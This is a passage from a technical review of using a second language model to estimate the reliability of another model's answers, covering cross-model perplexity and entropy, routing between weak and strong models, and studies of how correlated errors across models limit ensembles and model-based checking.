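Gorbett and Jana used seven chat models from five families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion), Gemma 3 (270 million), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 3 (7 billion). They formed up to 15 pairs in which the second model was at least as accurate as the first. They tested the pairs on up to 2,000 questions each from MMLU, GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, with and without a supporting passage. For comparison, they computed entropy and perplexity from the first model's own probabilities. The table gives the mean AUROC over all pairs.

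| Questions | First model's entropy | First model's perplexity | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passages | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without passages | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On MMLU, CMP did better than the first model's entropy in 12 of the 15 pairs. The largest gain was for OLMo's answers, which Qwen 7B ranked with an AUROC of 0.896. OLMo's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.503, so it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Part of the average gain comes from the six pairs in which the first model was OLMo or Gemma, whose own entropy was hardly better than chance. Over the other nine pairs, CMP had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for entropy.

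CMP did worse on TriviaQA. When Qwen 7B scored Llama 1B's answers to questions with passages, CMP had an AUROC of 0.688, while Llama 1B's own perplexity had 0.810. For Mistral's answers, CMP from Qwen 7B had an AUROC of 0.421, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy had 0.847. A formatting problem may explain some of these results. Llama 8B answered 67% of the questions correctly without passages but only 43% with them. Gorbett and Jana cut answers off after eight tokens, so some answers marked wrong may just have been unfinished.

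### How strong the second model has to be

On MMLU, CMP's AUROC barely correlated (0.12) with how much more accurate the second model was than the first. Llama 8B was only about five percentage points more accurate than OLMo, yet its CMP on OLMo's answers had an AUROC of 0.822. Gorbett and Jana conclude that a different model of the same size is enough for such questions, because models from different families make different confident errors. On TriviaQA with passages, the correlation was 0.63. Gorbett and Jana argue that open questions require a second model with knowledge the first one lacks.

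However, the MMLU correlation leaves out two pairs with nearly equal accuracy, and CMP did poorly in both. Mistral and OLMo each answered 56% of the questions correctly. OLMo's CMP on Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.584, compared with 0.720 for Mistral's own entropy. With both pairs included, the correlation rises to 0.32. These results give little reason to expect a second model of equal accuracy to help much, although one of equal size can be enough.

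### Surprise at wording

Like other measures based on token probabilities, CMP depends on wording. If the first model writes "the Bard of Avon" where the second would have written "Shakespeare", CMP is high even though the two answers mean the same thing. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this weakness and consider CME less sensitive to wording.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had already encountered this problem in *SelfCheckGPT*, where they used LLaMA 30B to score biographies written by GPT-3. They measured how well the scores detected sentences with errors, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which would be 0.73 for random scores on their data. GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 0.83, but LLaMA's reached only 0.75, and other second models were close to random. They attribute this to differences in how the models write. The entropy of LLaMA's probabilities reached 0.81, which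 supports the view that entropy is less sensitive to wording.

People also use perplexity to identify a text's author, because it carries so much information about style. *DACTYL* (2025) describes a detector that identifies AI-written text by comparing the predictions of two models. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that models assign lower perplexity to their own text, and that models acting as judges tend to prefer low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it.

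In Gorbett and Jana's results, CMP worked better when the scoring model came from the same family as the answering model, which fits badly with their emphasis on diversity. They scored answers from Llama 1B and Qwen 0.5B with two larger models of similar size, one from each family. The same-family scorer had the higher AUROC in all seven comparisons, though one was almost a tie. On TriviaQA without passages, the AUROC for Llama 1B's answers was 0.938 with Llama 8B and 0.738 with Qwen 7B. Llama 8B was also more accurate on those questions, but on MMLU it was less accurate than Qwen 7B and still did slightly better as a scorer (0.817 against 0.786). Familiar style may explain this pattern, because when two models write alike, more of the remaining surprise may concern the facts. But related models may also have learned the same false belief, and then CMP is low for a wrong answer.

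### Long reasoning

One mistake barely changes the cross-model perplexity (CMP) of a long solution, because CMP is based on an average over all the tokens. Suppose the second model gives a probability of 0.9 to 99 tokens and 0.01 to one wrong digit. The CMP is 1.16, compared with 1.11 if all 100 tokens had a probability of 0.9. A correct solution in a less familiar style, with a probability of 0.8 for every token, has a CMP of 1.25, so it looks worse than the solution with the mistake. The wrong digit also raises the probability of later wrong numbers that follow from it.

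On GSM8K, scoring only the final number gave an average AUROC of 0.62 over eight pairs, compared with 0.66 for scoring the whole solution. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) instead trains the second model to estimate how likely the reasoning is, given the question and the final answer. This estimate also takes a single pass.

Coding agents, which write and run programs over many steps, produce much longer texts. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to score the text of one with 480 billion and predict whether the agent's next action would run without an error. Before a failure, entropy was higher than usual in the agent's reasoning but lower in the action, so averaging the two partly cancelled the signal. Measuring them separately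 raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.76.

Training the small model on the agent's transcripts helped more, since an untrained one reached only 0.61. A much weaker second model can therefore be useful, but Grotov and Malykh also fitted a logistic regression to labelled actions, a step that Gorbett and Jana's method does not need. The resulting probabilities had a worse ECE than always predicting the average success rate (0.024 against 0.008), but a better Brier score (0.101 against 0.129) because they separated likely failures from likely successes.

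Grotov and Malykh then made the agent plan again whenever the predicted chance of success was low. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the share of actions that failed fell from 21% to 15%, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens. But it solved fewer tasks, 44% instead of 49%. The new plan often didn't lead to a solution, and some of the blocked actions would have worked. Part of the drop in solved tasks could be chance, since the test covered 500 tasks in a single run.

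### What a single pass saves

A language model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but writes new text one token at a time, so scoring a 256-token solution takes one pass, while writing one takes 256 successive steps. Gorbett and Jana compared their measures with several alternatives on pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. The table gives the mean AUROC.

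| Method | New text needed | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA without passages | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP | None | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| CME | None | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| P(True), asked of the second model | None | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Whether the two models' answers match | One answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

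(For P(True) on GSM8K, another experiment in the paper gives 0.463, with different values even for the same pairs.)

Gorbett and Jana say that methods that generate new answers can be more accurate than CMP, and on mathematics the difference is very large. A second model that solves the problem itself isn't misled by the first model's working. On MMLU, comparing answers is no better than CMP in practice, but a one-letter answer takes only one step to write, so CMP saves little computation. It saves most on long solutions, where it is least accurate. It may work best as a first filter that selects answers for a check that needs more computation.

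### Sending hard questions to a stronger model

A company can reduce its costs by letting a small model answer most questions and sending only the hard ones to a large model, which is called routing. With CMP, the large model scores every answer of the small one, then writes its own answer only where CMP is high. If $a_w$ and $a_s$ are the accuracies of the weak and strong models and $a(c)$ is the accuracy when a share $c$ of questions goes to the strong one, the recovered part of the gap is

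$$\text{PGR}(c) = \frac{a(c) - a_w}{a_s - a_w}$$

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one 80%. If sending half of the questions to the strong model raises accuracy to 76%, the router recovers 0.8 of the gap, while sending a random half would recover 0.5. *RouteLLM* (2024) introduced the average of this fraction over all values of $c$ as a measure of routers. Random routing therefore scores 0.5, although Gorbett and Jana describe it as scoring 0.

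CMP averaged 0.80 on MMLU, compared with 0.55 for the first model's entropy. On GSM8K, the averages were 0.63 and 0.58, and CMP was better in 14 of 15 pairs. On TriviaQA with passages, the two were almost equal (0.668 and 0.665). In some pairs the average was above 1, which is possible because the weak model is sometimes right where the strong one is wrong.

Most routers choose a model from the question alone. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested such routers with 33 models on 21 datasets and found that most performed alike, and that several, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model in that benchmark averaged 68.0 and the best router 71.9, while choosing the best model for every question would have averaged 91.6. CMP has more information because it also uses the small model's answer, but computing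 it requires the large model to process every question.

### Whether a consistent answer can skip the check

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, reduce computation by using the second model only for some questions. The first model writes ten answers, and an entailment model measures how far they agree. The system accepts the answer if agreement is very high and flags an error if it is very low. Otherwise, the second model also writes ten answers, and the system decides based on how far they agree with the first model's.

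The experiments covered 20 pairs of models on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, checking every question raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. Keeping 95% of that gain required checking 72 to 87% of the questions, depending on the dataset, while keeping 70% required checking 40 to 49%. Even a weaker second model helped, though checking a moderate share of the questions with it worked better than checking all of them.

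*LipoAgent* (2026), a system for designing the fatty molecules that carry drugs, applies a similar rule. It accepts predictions above a confidence threshold and sends only the rest to a verifier.

Critics of this rule point out that it exempts confident errors. *HACK* (2025) studied wrong answers to questions that the model could answer correctly. The model was highly certain in 9 to 43% of these errors, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that existing remedies had little effect on such errors. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence than its agreement with a well-sourced external record.

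A second model helps detect self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B to their classifier, its AUROC on such errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ rose from 0.825 to 0.879. Using a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters instead still raised it to 0.845.

Both sides have a point, because one counts the errors found per check and the other counts the errors that reach users. Suppose a model gives 600 consistent answers, of which 30 are wrong, and 400 varied ones, of which 160 are wrong. A check on a varied answer is eight times as likely to find an error, so a tight budget should go there first. But if only varied answers are checked, the 30 consistent errors will reach users with the highest confidence. If a wrong answer could do serious harm, skipping the consistent answers is a poor way to save money, especially when a first check can take a single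 pass. It is uncertain how well CMP would catch these errors, because Gorbett and Jana grouped answers by which model was right and not by how confident the first model was.

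## Errors that different models share

Any method that compares models relies on the assumption that they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose five models each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time, and all five are wrong on about one question in 400. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, and all five agree on the wrong answer the other 30%. The errors of real models are partly correlated, so their results fall between these two cases.

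### How many independent models a group is worth

Record each model's result on a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If these results have the same variance $v$ for every model and a correlation of $r$ for every pair, the average over $m$ models has a variance of

$$\frac{v}{m}\bigl(1 + (m-1)\,r\bigr)$$

For $n$ independent models, the variance would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

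$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Five models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of $r = 0.5$ count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent models. A hundred such models count as 1.98, and no number of them can count as more than $1/r$, which is 2.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature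 hardly changed the effective number of models.

The correct answer in this test was the one most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed on many of the items. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority opinions. But even on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

The effective number also does not determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. Model A fails on questions 1 and 2, and model B fails on 1 and 3. If model C fails on 1 and 4, all three fail on question 1, but if C fails on 2 and 3, no question is missed by all three. In both cases each pair shares exactly one error, so the pairwise correlations are all zero and the effective number is 3.

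Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all fail on the same problem. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could be right on more than 94.8%. The joint failure rate is about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, though, a few mistakes in the answer key would change the result considerably.

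### How often two wrong models give the same answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It uses the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement on right answers, which any two accurate models will show.

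On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair of models chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions both got wrong. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. The HuggingFace questions mostly have ten options, and the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Nearly every pair agreed more often than expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how the agreement depends on what the two models have in common. The first row of the table gives the agreement between two models of average accuracy from different developers, and the other rows show how much each change adds to it.

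| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Different developers, average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | not available |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| Both models more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.050 | +0.135 |

On Helm, how often two models make the same errors depends far more on their accuracy than on whether they share a developer. When both are wrong, two strong models from different companies give the same answer more often than two average models from the same company. Some pairs make almost identical errors for no known reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between them.

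Models also shared errors in a task without fixed options. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared these with their own ratings. The models' deviations from the human ratings had an average correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies. Odd human ratings raise this figure, because they make all the models look wrong in the same direction.

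Random choice is a low baseline for the multiple-choice results, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistakes on a question fall on one option, 20% on another and 10% on the last, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option 54% of the time when both are wrong. Much of the 60% agreement on Helm could therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. A user who relies on that agreement will be misled whatever its cause.

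Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. When the key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer, and the study will count this as a shared error. Such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's counted errors because it makes few real ones.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so their raw agreement is high even if they have nothing in common. Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

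$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{M-1}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws one according to its own probabilities. $M$ is the number of options, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The result is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree.

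Suppose two models agree on 88% of questions with four options. If both are 90% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.813 and $\kappa$ is 0.36. If both are 60% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.413 and $\kappa$ is 0.80, so the same raw agreement indicates much greater similarity.

They applied the measure to 130 models on MMLU-Pro and a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy on both tests. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions than on easier ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. But the formula assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so plausible wrong options also raise $\kappa$.

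Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. The rate at which two models both accept a false claim depends on their error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ as well as on the correlation between their errors:

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept a quarter of all false claims and the correlation $r$ between their errors is 0.36, both accept 13% of the claims. Lowering $r$ to 0.26 reduces this share to 11%, while lowering both error rates to 20% instead reduces it to 10%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that the correlation was about 0.1 lower for pairs of models from different families than for pairs from the same family. The study used 15 open models and read each verdict from the model's internal state with a small classifier. The share of false claims that both models accepted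 was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, this share was slightly higher across families (8.9% against 8.4%), although the correlation was again lower.

### Similar answers to open questions

Different models also give similar answers to open-ended prompts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such prompts, including requests for mottos and product descriptions, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. The average embedding similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river.

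Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt can have similar embeddings even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20 and 32% of pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, the original study's main threshold. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time also used rivers.

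They also point out that the original study has no human comparison. Wenger and Kenett (2025) provide one in *We're Different, We're the Same*. On standardised creativity tests, answers from different models resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

None of this measures shared errors, because a metaphor can't be wrong, but numerical estimates come closer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probability forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 models with independent errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, but takes that range from other research. Forecast errors also correlate harmlessly when an unlikely event happens, because every sensible forecaster is then wrong in the same direction.

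### Ensembles made from one model

The cheapest ensemble is one model that answers several times, perhaps with different prompts or some added noise. Each answer then contains an error that the model makes every time, $b$, and a random part with variance $\sigma^2$. If the random parts are independent, the average of $N$ numerical answers has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

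Suppose a model overestimates a quantity by one order of magnitude on average, and its answers vary around that value with a standard deviation of half an order. Averaging thirty answers on a log scale lowers the expected squared error only from 1.25 to 1.01, because averaging reduces the random variation but not the error that the answers share.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 small models shared errors in their rough numerical estimates. A model's repeated answers to a question varied almost independently around their average, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the calculation method, which limits how much using different models can help.

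Rewording the prompt changes how a model approaches a question, but not what it learned in training. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, each with their own prompts and 50 samples per question. On the graduate science questions of GPQA, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every student who asked. (An average of only 2.5 students asked each question, so "every" is a weaker condition than it sounds.)

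Ding exposed some of this false agreement by shuffling the answer options. GPT-4.1's majority answer then had the same content as before on only 56% of the questions, so some of its consistency came from a bias toward certain option letters. A developer can detect this bias without a second model.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that varying the prompts made results worse on competition mathematics. Repeated attempts by gpt-oss-120b at a temperature of 1 already had error correlations near zero, and the wrong answers were scattered over many values, so varying the prompts could do little to reduce the correlation. Agreement between samples is therefore much better evidence on problems like these than on multiple-choice questions with a tempting wrong option.

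DiscoUQ, Jiang's method for rating the arguments behind a split vote, is meant to extract more information from a one-model ensemble. Its five copies of Qwen3.5-27B play roles such as a devil's advocate and a systematic verifier. Counting votes alone gives every three-to-two split a confidence of 0.6, even though the copies may have disagreed for different reasons. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, the majority was right in 60% of close votes where both sides used the same evidence and differed only in their conclusions. When the sides used different evidence, the majority was right in only two of eight cases.

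On MMLU questions with close votes, DiscoUQ had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the vote count. The learned weights also worked on datasets they weren't trained on. When Jiang trained the method on three of the four datasets and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC stayed at 0.80. On ARC's harder science questions, 96% of which were answered correctly, DiscoUQ did worse than the vote count (0.77 against 0.80).

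DiscoUQ has almost no information to use when all five copies agree, which is when a shared error is most dangerous, because it gives every unanimous vote the same default ratings. Jiang reports an AUROC of 0.59 on unanimous StrategyQA answers, but it is hard to see how identical ratings could separate right answers from wrong ones.

### What agreement and disagreement can prove

Models still differ on many of their errors. Kim and colleagues' average of 60% on Helm means that two models that were both wrong chose different wrong options 40% of the time, and only one of the two is wrong on many other questions. In a smaller test by Chen, the best of 15 recent models answered 85% of a set of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, while at least one of the 15 was right on 97%. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that AI-written programs tended to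 fail on the same test cases, but less so than programs written by people. Because of these differences, the experiments described earlier could detect errors from disagreement among five models, or from the low probability a second model gave to an answer.

If two models give different answers to a question that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, however strongly their errors are correlated. Agreement between them doesn't guarantee that either is right, because both can make the same mistake.

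The table shows how correlated errors affect both signals for two hypothetical models. Each model is right 80% of the time, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer in 60% of cases.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| Different answers | 34% | 21% |
| Accuracy of answers they agree on | 96% | 91% |
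| Accuracy of the first model when they differ | 48% | 38% |
| First model's errors revealed by disagreement | 88% | 64% |

When models' errors are correlated, disagreement is still a strong warning, but it occurs less often and misses over a third of the first model's errors, compared with an eighth if the errors were independent. Agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 91%, but does not make it nearly certain. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority when they were not. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time, rather than 9.1%. A developer can measure how often agreed answers are right on labelled questions and use that share as the confidence in such answers.

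A majority vote can discard a right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When a strong model disagrees with a majority of weaker ones, checking the question is therefore safer than accepting the majority's answer.

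Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims is false. In the models' written answers, this check caught between 30 and 78% of the false claims that both had accepted, depending on the dataset and settings. It can't catch the rest, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one are consistent with themselves and each other.
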